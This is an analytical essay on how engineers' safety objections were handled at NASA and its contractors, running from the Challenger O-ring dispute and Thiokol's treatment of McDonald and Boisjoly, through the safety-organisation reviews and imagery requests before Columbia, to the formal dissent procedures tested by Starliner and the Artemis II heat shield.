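After McDonald testified on February 14, Thiokol took away his staff and put him in charge of scheduling. For a time he reported to a man who had once worked for him. A new general manager later made him director of special projects, but the company kept him away from Marshall, where he had been working on the failure investigation. Thiokol named Boisjoly coordinator of the seal redesign, but he found that other people were presenting his work to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him.

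Both men told the commission about this at its last hearing, on May 2. McDonald said he believed he was being punished for being right, and Boisjoly thought retaliation was a distinct possibility. Rogers told Kilminster that the treatment was "shocking" and asked him to let Thiokol's management know. The commission had heard the testimony in private but then released it.

Thiokol had a partial defence. It was reorganising the whole booster programme after the accident and had moved Kilminster as well. Thompson, who had also opposed the launch and testified, kept his assignment. Ebeling had lost the task force to another manager, but at first accepted the explanation that he was overworked and the other manager had too little to do. But the reorganisation doesn't explain why Thiokol kept McDonald and Boisjoly away from NASA. Charles Locke, Thiokol's chairman, later acknowledged that the company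 had wanted to prevent friction after McDonald's harsh comments about the agency, but denied intending to punish either man.

More than 30 Democratic senators protested in a letter, and NASA's inspector general began an investigation. Ed Garrison, who headed Thiokol's aerospace group, told two senators in person that the transfers were not a punishment and that NASA had nothing to do with them. But Locke had just told the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission had finished, because the company did not pay people to wander around the country "gossiping". This remark particularly upset the senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*.

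Representative Edward Markey introduced a joint resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of McDonald and other engineers who had spoken freely. Thiokol then relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints, according to KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald*. Shuttles flew again in 1988 with the new joints.

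Boisjoly disputed that things had ended well. He said McDonald merely got his old job back, while senior managers controlled the redesign and people who had kept quiet were promoted. The company had announced that Boisjoly would work with NASA again, but he found the atmosphere so hostile that he stopped work in July 1986 and did not return, going on extended sick leave and then disability pay at 60% of his salary. McDonald stayed until 2001, but The Salt Lake Tribune reports that resentment of him persisted and that the company gave him make-work tasks in the 1990s.

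### Where the protection came from

The commission could embarrass Thiokol but had no say over its staff, whereas Congress could threaten its income. Thiokol depended heavily on NASA, which had begun looking for a second supplier of booster motors before the accident. That dependence gave Thiokol's managers a reason to please Marshall on January 27 and to please Congress in May.

It is hard to say how much Markey's resolution achieved by itself. Both obituaries credit his threat, but Boisjoly attributed the change to angry senators, and the company was also facing bad publicity and the inspector general's investigation. All of this followed the May 2 hearing, where the engineers testified under oath about how they had been treated. Boisjoly recalled Locke telling them that their testimony had hurt the company more than everything published before it.

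This kind of protection also weakens over time. The commission was temporary, and Locke had already said publicly that he expected things to change once it ended. Congress could make Thiokol give McDonald a title, but it could not supervise his assignments for the next 15 years or make Boisjoly's colleagues speak to him. The two Boeing engineers who won their dispute over computer networks had even less support, because nobody threatened Boeing's contracts over how the company reviewed their performance.

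### Did managers override the engineers?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. McDonald said he felt pressure because NASA had turned the burden of proof around. Marshall had made him prove in detail at earlier reviews that his hardware was ready to fly, but this time Thiokol had to prove that it was not. He testified on February 10 that NASA had asked Thiokol to reconsider, but two weeks later he could not remember whether NASA had asked or Thiokol had volunteered.

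In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage they would once have considered alarming. Each time engineers and managers found damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the next decision started from that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers on the teleconference followed NASA's rules and rejected the engineers' case because it did not meet NASA's ordinary standards of evidence.

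*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, also argues that the commission judged events with hindsight and dismissed what Marshall's staff told it. In its account, Mulloy and his colleagues sincerely believed that the joints were safe, so they saw no danger to report. They also did not know that Thiokol's top managers were in the room in Utah or that these managers had overruled their engineers. This is a fair point about Hardy, who was in Alabama, but it is less persuasive for Mulloy and Reinartz, who were with McDonald in Florida while he gave them reasons to cancel the launch.

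Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the commission's. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had thought the O-ring damage undesirable but acceptable for flight. Boisjoly immediately contradicted him, saying that those who knew the joint best had been extremely concerned. Ebeling had wanted to stop shipping motors until Thiokol fixed the joint, but admitted that he had not told the right people. So some engineers never fully accepted the risk, even though they did not say so in their official presentations. The commission's account is stronger for the night before the launch, because Thiokol's executives knew that Boisjoly and Thompson still objected and excluded them from the vote.

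### What could an auditor have found beforehand?

The two explanations call for different kinds of audit. If the main problem was that managers overrode a warning, an audit in 1985 would have come too early to catch it, and the engineers needed someone they could phone on the night of January 27 who had the power to delay the launch. If almost everyone had come to accept the risk, an auditor could have spent months before the launch examining the evidence, but would have had to question conclusions that both NASA and Thiokol had approved.

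An auditor who checked only whether NASA was following its own procedures might have passed the boosters. In July 1985, after serious damage to the joint next to the nozzle, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which forbids flights until engineers fix a problem or show that it is safe. Mulloy lifted it for one flight after another, as the rules allowed. The constraint did not cover the joints between the segments, one of which later destroyed Challenger. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system marked the O-ring problems as closed, although nobody had fixed them. Mulloy called this a clerical error. The closure followed a letter from McDonald himself, who had asked to stop the monthly reports because a task force was already working on the joint.

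A more curious auditor would have asked why a problem without a solution was closed, and could also have compared O-ring damage with temperature. Neither NASA nor Thiokol did this properly before the launch. Of the 24 earlier flights, 20 had taken place at 66°F or above, and three of these had O-ring problems in the joints between segments. All four flights below 63°F had them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems is

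C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

or about 1 in 300. The 75°F flight that had so impressed Mulloy and Hardy was one of the three exceptions among the 20 warmer flights, and it did little to weaken the pattern. The calculation does not predict what would happen at 29°F, Thiokol's estimate for the O-rings at launch, but it would have given Boisjoly the number he lacked.

An auditor with access to both organisations could also have compared the task force's worried memos in Thiokol's internal files with the calm presentations that Marshall received. Marshall's managers said they had never seen the memos. The contract would have helped explain the task force's slow progress, because it offered Thiokol up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record.

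But reviewers also have to insist on an adequate answer. In 1980 a NASA committee checking whether the shuttle's propulsion was fit to fly worried about leaks and the opening of the joint. It recommended a thorough test programme, including firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that earlier tests were good enough and that careful assembly would keep the joints safe. The committee accepted this, and the first shuttle flew in 1981 without the tests. The Rogers Commission later recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, but independence would not have helped this committee, which had recommended the right tests but did not insist on them.

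## Why did repeated outside reviews not strengthen NASA's safety staff before Columbia?

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers on the ground wanted photographs of the damage but never got them. When the shuttle returned on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

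NASA created a headquarters safety office at the Rogers Commission's request more than 16 years before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced what became of that request and found that several later reviewers had told NASA its safety staff still lacked independence. The board was arguing for a reorganisation, so it may have favoured the harshest passages when summarising these reviews.

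### An office without authority

The weakness in NASA's safety staff predated the shuttle. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in January 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and required separate safety offices at headquarters and at the centres that ran human spaceflight. But these offices' funding was tied to the programmes they were supposed to watch.

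The Rogers Commission found that safety staff had been missing from critical discussions. In June 1986 it recommended that NASA create a safety office headed by an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of the agency. The office was to be independent of the programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout NASA and enough staff to exercise it, but the commission could not order NASA to comply.

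NASA created the office in July with the recommended rank and reporting line, the parts of the recommendation that were easiest to see from outside. The office quickly began studies of overtime, spare parts and problems in flight, but it did not have the direct authority that was also recommended. The board found that each spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

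### The reviews that followed

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the new arrangement in 1990. It could publish its findings and advise Congress, but NASA was free to reject its advice. The office concluded that NASA still had no "independent and effective safety organization", because the field safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. Most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA never introduced it, and the board found the same problem in 2003.

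In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. It shifted to relying mainly on reviews and performance figures, dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, and lost much of its own safety expertise. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that November and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

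The panel reviewed the change when it had only just begun, years before the damage showed. Even so, managers could cite its favourable report in reply to anyone at NASA who thought the cuts were dangerous.

After several close calls, NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team in 1999. The team could examine the shuttle's systems and maintenance, but only NASA could act on its advice. The team warned that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, that cost-cutting was weakening risk management, and that the safety organisation was not independent enough. It wanted safety staff to oversee the programme again, not just act as "safety auditors".

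NASA formed another group to respond to this and earlier reviews. In the passages the board quotes from its December 2000 report, the group recommended that NASA improve communication by removing barriers, encouraging trust and finding more ways to pass messages through the organisation. This was a reasonable answer to one of the assessment team's complaints, but it gave safety staff no more power over the managers who received their messages.

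In April 2002 the advisory panel's former chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that NASA's management of the shuttle had prompted the panel's strongest safety concern in 15 years, according to Orlando Weekly. He said he had "never been as worried" about shuttle safety.

NASA had already replaced several of the panel's members. A panel needs new members, but because NASA's Administrator chooses them, outsiders can't easily tell whether members were replaced to renew the panel or to punish criticism. The remaining members may have had the same difficulty.

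The last proposal came in July 2002 from a 14-member task force studying whether private companies could take over more shuttle work. Like the earlier reviewers, the task force could only make recommendations, but its proposal was the most specific. NASA, the contractor and an independent safety organisation would each hold a "key" to every launch, and any of them could stop it. The task force also warned that some reporting arrangements might expose workers who raised safety concerns. Safety staff still had no such key when Columbia launched six months later.

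### The requests for images

Engineers studying the launch film noticed the foam strike on January 17, the day after launch. It was larger than any they had seen, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The military had telescopes and satellites that might have helped. Formal procedures for using them had long existed, though the agency had rarely done so, according to a NASA teaching case (NASA, 2011).

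More than 30 engineers from NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a manager responsible for it, but nobody gave it that status. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, recalls in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011) that members asked who was responsible for the team and never got an answer.

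The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, made the decisions about the flight. The board called the engineers' charter "fuzzy" and found that they had little direct connection to Ham's team. It considered this weak connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication that followed.

Three requests for images set out by different routes, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed them:

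| Date | From | To | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group studying launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Hale telephoned the military on January 22 |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked the military what a request would involve |
| January 21 | Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle programme was not seeking images |

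Rocha's email asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help, and the whole team supported the request. Because the mission's managers had taken so little part in the team's work, the team sent the request through the engineers' own chain of command. The managers later saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than an operational need.

Hale's call on January 22 started the military's planning. Austin then told Ham about the inquiries, and she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None of them knew of one. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

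The New York Times (2003) reported that Ham said she had never learned of the engineers' requests. The board replied that she had not asked the team analysing the strike. According to notes the board obtained, Ham also said that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

The cancellation of the imagery request was mainly a response to Hale's inquiry, but the Debris Assessment Team took it as a refusal of its own request. A contractor manager said NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The team wanted images to find out whether the wing was dangerously damaged, but managers wanted evidence of danger before requesting any.

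That afternoon Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of potentially grave hazards. He reminded his managers of the safety posters that told staff to speak up. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to ask for the images through her own channels. Rocha declined, expecting that shuttle managers would refuse again without firm data. Conte and a colleague raised the request anyway with Leroy Cain, a flight director. After checking, Cain wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

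The engineers presented their analysis to a packed room on January 24. They had found no proof that the shuttle was unsafe, but they stressed how uncertain the result was. An hour later, another manager summarised the findings for Ham's team. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham focused on whether the flight was in danger, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

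By then the dissent had weakened. On January 26 Rocha accepted a final piece of analysis indicating that damage near the landing gear would not endanger the shuttle. The next day he and several other engineers told a manager that they agreed with the team's overall conclusion, although most still wanted pictures. After the accident, managers said that engineers with safety concerns had a duty to raise them. That is partly fair, but team members told investigators that they had expected ridicule if they pressed the point.

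Rocha later wondered whether the team should have filed a "chit", a form that would have required the engineering support room to answer officially. A chit would at least have made it easier for Ham's team to see who was asking.

### What the safety staff did

Safety representatives attended meetings at every level, including those of the Debris Assessment Team, but the board found them passive. The representative on the team agreed with its analysis. The safety staff mentioned the foam strike only twice in their log for the flight.

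Mike Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, did try to act. On January 22 he discussed a possible request for images with a safety manager in Houston, who had been told that the strike was similar to earlier ones. Card also spoke to Bryan O'Connor, the associate administrator for safety, who said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, held the position that the Rogers Commission had proposed in 1986. At a review before the flight that preceded the Columbia mission, he had asked for an assessment of the foam hazard. But when engineers needed support during the Columbia mission, he left the decision to the people who had already refused them.

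A week later Card and William Readdy, who ran NASA's spaceflight office, discussed an offer of military help in photographing the shuttle, but the military took no pictures. The New York Times reported that a top official had turned such an offer down. Readdy wrote in a memorandum that because Ham's team had found no danger, NASA would accept only at low priority and without interfering with the mission.

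The structure of the safety organisation made it unlikely that anyone would challenge the shuttle's managers. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so a programme with less money could buy less safety work. The shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one. One official in Houston represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch, this official ran a safety review for headquarters that assessed work they were themselves responsible for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's inspector general had criticised this overlap in March 2001.

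### Would more authority have helped?

The simplest explanation, which fits the history of the reviews well, is that NASA was free to ignore the outsiders' advice. It could respond to each warning by creating a new office or another study group.

A lack of authority explains the flight less well. O'Connor chose to defer rather than being overruled, although his office was senior enough to ask the engineers what they needed. Headquarters safety staff already signed the certificate that declared a shuttle ready to fly. A third key would have turned that signature into a veto, but this would have helped little if safety staff saw no reason to use it. Columbia's damage also happened after launch, so they would have needed power over the mission as well. The board said that an independent safety body should be able to intervene during a flight.

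Funding helps to explain why safety staff saw no reason to object. The board found that safety offices could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could only approve the engineers' work or argue against people who nearly always had more information. With money of its own, a safety office could have tested the wing panels before Columbia flew, as the board did afterwards. The board did not report that anyone kept quiet about the foam to protect a budget.

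### Budget and schedule

NASA was also short of money. The board found that the shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade, and the agency had repeatedly taken money from it to cover overruns on the International Space Station. In 2001 the General Accounting Office warned that many key areas of the shuttle programme did not have enough qualified staff.

These cuts help explain the lost inspections and the thin safety staff. They are a weaker explanation for NASA's refusal to fund safety offices centrally, since NASA could have done so by moving existing money from the programmes to headquarters. Programme managers would have lost the most, because they would no longer have controlled how much safety work to buy. This is an inference from how the funding worked, as the board does not record NASA's reasons for refusing.

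The schedule mattered more during the flight. NASA had promised to launch a section of the space station by February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 it had no slack left. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, was also due to help manage the next shuttle launch. Under NASA's rules, a serious foam problem could delay that launch.

On January 21 Ham reviewed the argument that had allowed shuttles to keep flying after an earlier foam strike and called it "lousy". The board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch. Ham also worried that turning Columbia for the photographs would interrupt its experiments.

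It is hard to prove that the schedule caused the refusal. The board wrote only that the deadline "may have" begun to influence managers' decisions, and losing a shuttle would have set the schedule back far more than a few hours of photography. The pressure probably made it easier for managers to accept the comforting belief that foam was a maintenance problem. They already thought of it that way because foam had hit shuttles for more than 20 years without destroying one.

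### Could the engineers have proved the danger without images?

The engineering team had more evidence than it used, though its defenders argue that managers set it an impossible test. The board agreed that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, as it had before Challenger, by requiring engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe rather than requiring proof that it was safe.

The team's main tool was Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles' thickness. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts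 about applying it to such a large object.

A similar formula, based on tests with ice, covered the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. It predicted that debris would go through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam was light enough for the panel to survive. The actual foam strike made the fatal hole in one of these panels.

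Rocha later said that the team should have made a much simpler calculation. Suppose a piece of foam of mass m and speed v slows steadily to a stop over its own length L, and the force on the wing rises and falls smoothly, in the shape of half a sine wave. The peak force is then

F = πmv² / 4L

The team's inputs to Crater imply that the debris had a mass of about 1.7 pounds and a speed of about 700 feet per second. For a piece 20 inches long, the peak force of a head-on hit is roughly 12,000 pounds. In a glancing blow at 20 degrees, about 4,000 pounds of that would push directly into the surface. Rocha concluded that a force of thousands of pounds would break a carbon panel.

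This would have given Rocha a much better argument for the pictures, because one of the 15 possible impacts that the team considered, the only one on the carbon edge, would have been fatal. It would not have proved that Columbia was in danger, since nobody knew where the foam had hit and 12 of the 15 impacts were on tiles.

The team also presented its evidence badly. One slide had a reassuring title about how cautious the test data were, but the figures showing that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appeared only at the bottom. A safety office with its own analysts might have noticed this. The office's representative at the team's meetings did not object.

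The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress in 2003 that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported. When NASA later studied how it might have rescued the crew or repaired the wing, it assumed that the first pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to go outside to look. An early request for pictures would still have mattered, because both a rescue and a repair needed time.

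### The board's alternative

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority because it did not think another advisory body would be enough. The authority's engineers would work outside the shuttle program's budget and chain of command, own the shuttle's technical requirements, and decide on any waivers. Headquarters would pay them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff, which it had lacked.

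The board's models included the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches that the corporation verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This suggests that independent checking helps, but the rockets and customers also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the checking.

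The board expected resistance inside NASA, and Congress was already looking for signs of it on September 4, 2003, nine days after the board reported. In the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, welcomed the NASA Administrator's promise to accept the findings. But he worried that NASA was "trumpeting" changes to its safety organisation that did not appear to address any of the problems the board found.

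## Has a formal right to dissent worked at NASA since Columbia?

After losing Columbia, NASA gave engineers who disagree with a technical decision a written right to appeal it. It also gave some engineers outside each programme a say in whether the programme may accept a risk. Two recent disputes tested these arrangements. In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in Boeing's Starliner capsule after several of its thrusters had failed. In 2026 it had to decide whether to send a crew around the Moon with a type of heat shield that was damaged on its previous flight.

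### What the board proposed and what NASA built

The Columbia board wanted its independent technical authority to make decisions as well as give advice. According to the list of powers published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority would be able to waive the shuttle's technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

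NASA at first planned something similar. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes a system of "warrant holders" independent of the programmes' managers and money, modelled on a Navy safety programme. According to SpaceRef, the group that checked NASA's preparations for returning the shuttle to flight thought the new authority met the board's intent.

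NASA later dropped the warrants and delegated the authority through its ordinary management chain. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. At Goddard, engineering authority passes from the Administrator through the chief engineer and the centre's director to the lead systems engineer on each project. That engineer knows the project far better than a distant warrant holder would, but also works with the project's manager every day.

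NASA's governance handbook (2023) requires the technical authorities to agree formally before a programme accepts a risk to safety or mission success. The people who would take the risk, such as astronauts, must also agree. An authority who refuses can therefore delay a flight but might not make the final decision, because the associate administrator oversees both the authorities and the programmes. The handbook also encourages faster decisions, or "decision velocity", which may make a refusal less welcome.

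The handbook says that NASA funds the authorities separately from the programmes, as the board wanted. But in a decision memo written 15 years after the accident, NASA (2018) was still planning to define the minimum authority that needed independent funding and to look for gaps.

The board also found that safety offices could not do their own analysis, a weakness the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) addresses. NASA (2004) said the center draws on specialists from across the country for independent tests and reviews. Engineers soon brought their objections to the center. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) records a dissenting opinion the center received about a possible loss of control in flight.

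| Arrangement | Who pays | Can it stop a flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority, as the board proposed it | NASA headquarters | In effect yes, by refusing a waiver or declining to verify readiness |
| Technical authorities, as NASA adopted them | NASA, separately from programmes | They can withhold concurrence, but senior managers can settle the dispute |
| NESC | NASA headquarters | No, it can only advise |
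| Formal dissent | Runs through the technical authorities | Only if a manager who hears the appeal agrees |

### How an engineer appeals

Formal dissent, which NASA called "dissenting opinion" until 2020, is for a substantive disagreement that an individual thinks important enough for higher managers to review. The dissenter first notifies a technical authority. The two sides then agree on a description of the dispute, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. A dissenter who is not satisfied with the decision can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator. Under the older procedure in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, managers had to give the dissenter their decision in writing and keep it in the programme's records.

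This would have helped Rodney Rocha, who held back his email about Columbia to avoid jumping the chain of command. NASA now forbids retribution and expects technical authorities to seek out people who disagree, treat them fairly, and make sure someone collects the necessary data.

But the procedure applies only once someone has made a decision, and the dissenter must bring a well-supported argument. Hyde and colleagues also warn against "churn", which includes disputes that drag on without a formal filing and threats to file that delay a programme. Managers have good reason to want disputes settled, but an engineer who suspects a problem and doesn't yet have the evidence could easily conclude that it is too early to file and unhelpful to keep arguing.

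### Starliner

Starliner took off on June 5, 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight that NASA expected to last 8 to 14 days. Near the station, five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent about two months testing thrusters and arguing about whether the astronauts could return in the capsule.

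NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and released the 311-page report on February 19, 2026. The investigators based their account of how people made decisions on 66 interviews with staff ranging from senior managers to line engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes interviewees who remembered yelling in meetings and "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt that NASA had to show Boeing's spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Roulette of Reuters reported a complaint that the teams had no clear path for resolving conflicts.

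These are recollections of a stressful summer, and shouting does not prove that anyone ignored a sound argument. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a more serious passage. The technical authorities, the space station programme and flight operations staff felt managers undervalued or ignored their input. It took a "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. NASA's rules already required the technical authorities' concurrence, so even people with a formal say felt they were not heard. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking "Why bother?" because a manager had already chosen a direction.

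The appeal procedure was badly suited to this dispute because for weeks there was no final decision to appeal against. The team managing the mission published no agendas for its meetings, so people went to all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. An engineer could object to the way that decision seemed to be heading, but under NASA's procedure this counted as an everyday disagreement for the programme to handle.

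#### Why nobody declared a mishap

NASA could have moved responsibility for the investigation from the programme to its safety office by declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call". It declared a close call in 2019, when Starliner failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed flight, but made no declaration in 2024.

The Starliner flight appears to have qualified as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious class, which covers unexpected departures from controlled flight and losses of $2 million or more. NASA applied that label only when it released the report. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, put the cost at about 100 times the threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He said he was not comparing the flight with the shuttle disasters.

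It is unclear why managers did not declare a mishap in 2024. The rules gave them discretion, because whether an event counts as a close call depends partly on what senior leaders judge to be important. They also had a motive, since NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts and declaring a mishap would have made it harder to treat a return on Starliner as the normal plan. NASA acknowledged in 2026 that the aim of having two companies had influenced engineering and operational decisions, but that does not prove that anyone held back a declaration because of it. Under the Columbia board's proposal, engineers outside the programme would have decided whether the thruster failures counted as an anomaly.

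#### What the safety panel saw

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel followed the dispute as it happened and at first gave a very different account from the investigators'. The panel wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice". It also praised NASA for demanding proof that the return would be safe instead of making dissenters prove it unsafe.

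By December 2025, a month after the investigators finished, the panel was much more critical. Charlie Precourt, a panel member, said that Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme had signalled that they expected the crew to return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed. The panel found that because NASA had not declared a mishap, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). It recommended that NASA be required to declare a mishap after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

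The panel's sources help to explain its first account. The panel had attended formal reviews and relied heavily on talking to senior people, whereas the investigators also interviewed line engineers. The panel also wrote that account after NASA had made the safer choice, which may have made the process look better than it was. An engineer who complained in early 2025 about being ignored would have had to contradict the panel as well as the programme.

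But in that first report, the panel also said it could not see how NASA had come to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the part of Starliner that carries the crew, apparently without the data to justify it. One of those thrusters failed as the capsule returned empty. The investigators found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board.

#### Did independent engineers bring the crew home?

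In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025 in a SpaceX Dragon capsule, nine months after they left.

The independent engineers probably contributed to this decision. The programme needed the technical authorities' agreement, and several parts of NASA did not share its confidence in Starliner. The extra analysis also gave managers time to learn that they could not quantify the risk of further thruster failures. But it is unclear from the passage Roberto quotes who intervened to get that analysis, so the authorities may have needed help from someone more senior.

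Having a Dragon available mattered at least as much, because the objection would have been much harder to accept if Starliner had been the only way back. The station could house two more people for months, and Starliner had met the test goals that required a crew by the time it docked. NASA could therefore accept the objection without losing the mission or endangering the astronauts. Some interviewees thought that managers who had worked on the shuttle were used to accepting risk, because shuttle crews usually had no other way home.

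It is also unclear how much credit NASA's leaders deserve. The safety panel described the Administrator and his deputies as closely engaged throughout, but Isaacman later said leadership had failed at several levels, including the Administrator's.

The technical authorities may have less expertise to draw on when they next judge Starliner. The safety panel projected in its 2025 report that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were trying to resolve the last propulsion problems before another uncrewed flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

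### The Artemis II heat shield

In the Starliner case, NASA could accept the objection by using another spacecraft, but Artemis, its programme to return people to the Moon, had only one capsule, Orion. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. When the uncrewed Artemis I returned in December 2022, chunks of the shield had broken off, which engineers call spallation. The next flight, Artemis II, would carry a crew.

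Engineers had objected to this design years earlier, according to *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026). Charles Camarda is a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He explains that the Apollo capsules held their Avcoat in a honeycomb, whose walls stopped cracks from spreading. After an Orion test flight in 2014, NASA decided to switch to solid blocks. Engineers at Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion, which the programme's leaders dismissed.

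Camarda does not say how far up the engineers appealed or what answer they received. If he is right, they used NASA's procedure at a good time, before the agency had built the shield, but their appeal did not change the design. In 2019 a sample of the material cracked and shed pieces in a test chamber, but NASA kept the blocks.

#### The photographs and the review team

In March 2023 the Orion programme manager told reporters that the heat shield had lost more charred material than expected but still had a significant margin. The public learned more about the damage on May 1, 2024, when NASA's inspector general published photographs of it. The inspector general reports to Congress and the public as well as to the Administrator. Camarda had been raising the issue for 11 months by then, and the photographs gave him and other critics evidence they did not have to get from the programme.

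NASA's Moon to Mars programme, which runs Artemis, chartered the independent review team in April, before the photographs came out. The photographs therefore did not prompt the review, though managers may have known they were coming. The team was outside the Orion project, but the office that chartered it was also responsible for flying the mission. The team's chair was also a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, although the review was separate from the panel's work. If the panel later checked the review, it would be checking a colleague's work.

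Camarda makes harsher criticisms. He writes that the reviewers had no money for their own tests and little access to opposing views, and that their leader told them early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. NASA then redacted almost all of the report before publishing it. Camarda was not on the team, so his account of its discussions is second-hand. If the leader did insist on unanimity, though, the review left out the disagreement that the dissent procedure is meant to preserve. Camarda also says that NASA gave the NESC no funding for significant tests of the shield. Independent specialists are much less useful to a dissenter if they cannot afford the experiment in dispute.

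By October 2024 NASA had concluded that the probable cause was gas building up inside the Avcoat during Orion's skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and comes down again. In December NASA announced that Artemis II would fly with its existing heat shield but return on a different path. The safety panel had not yet reviewed the engineering.

#### The meeting in January 2026

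On January 8, 2026, three weeks after Isaacman took over, NASA discussed the evidence at its headquarters with Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, with two reporters present. Camarda had had one day to read hundreds of pages of technical material. By his account, Isaacman began by saying that the decision to fly with a crew was final. Camarda was not allowed to present his case, and neither the NESC nor the review team presented its findings.

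In a formal dissent, both sides describe the risks before a manager decides. Isaacman did not owe Camarda, a former employee, a formal hearing, and he gave him documents that the public could not see, but their meeting came after the decision and could only explain it.

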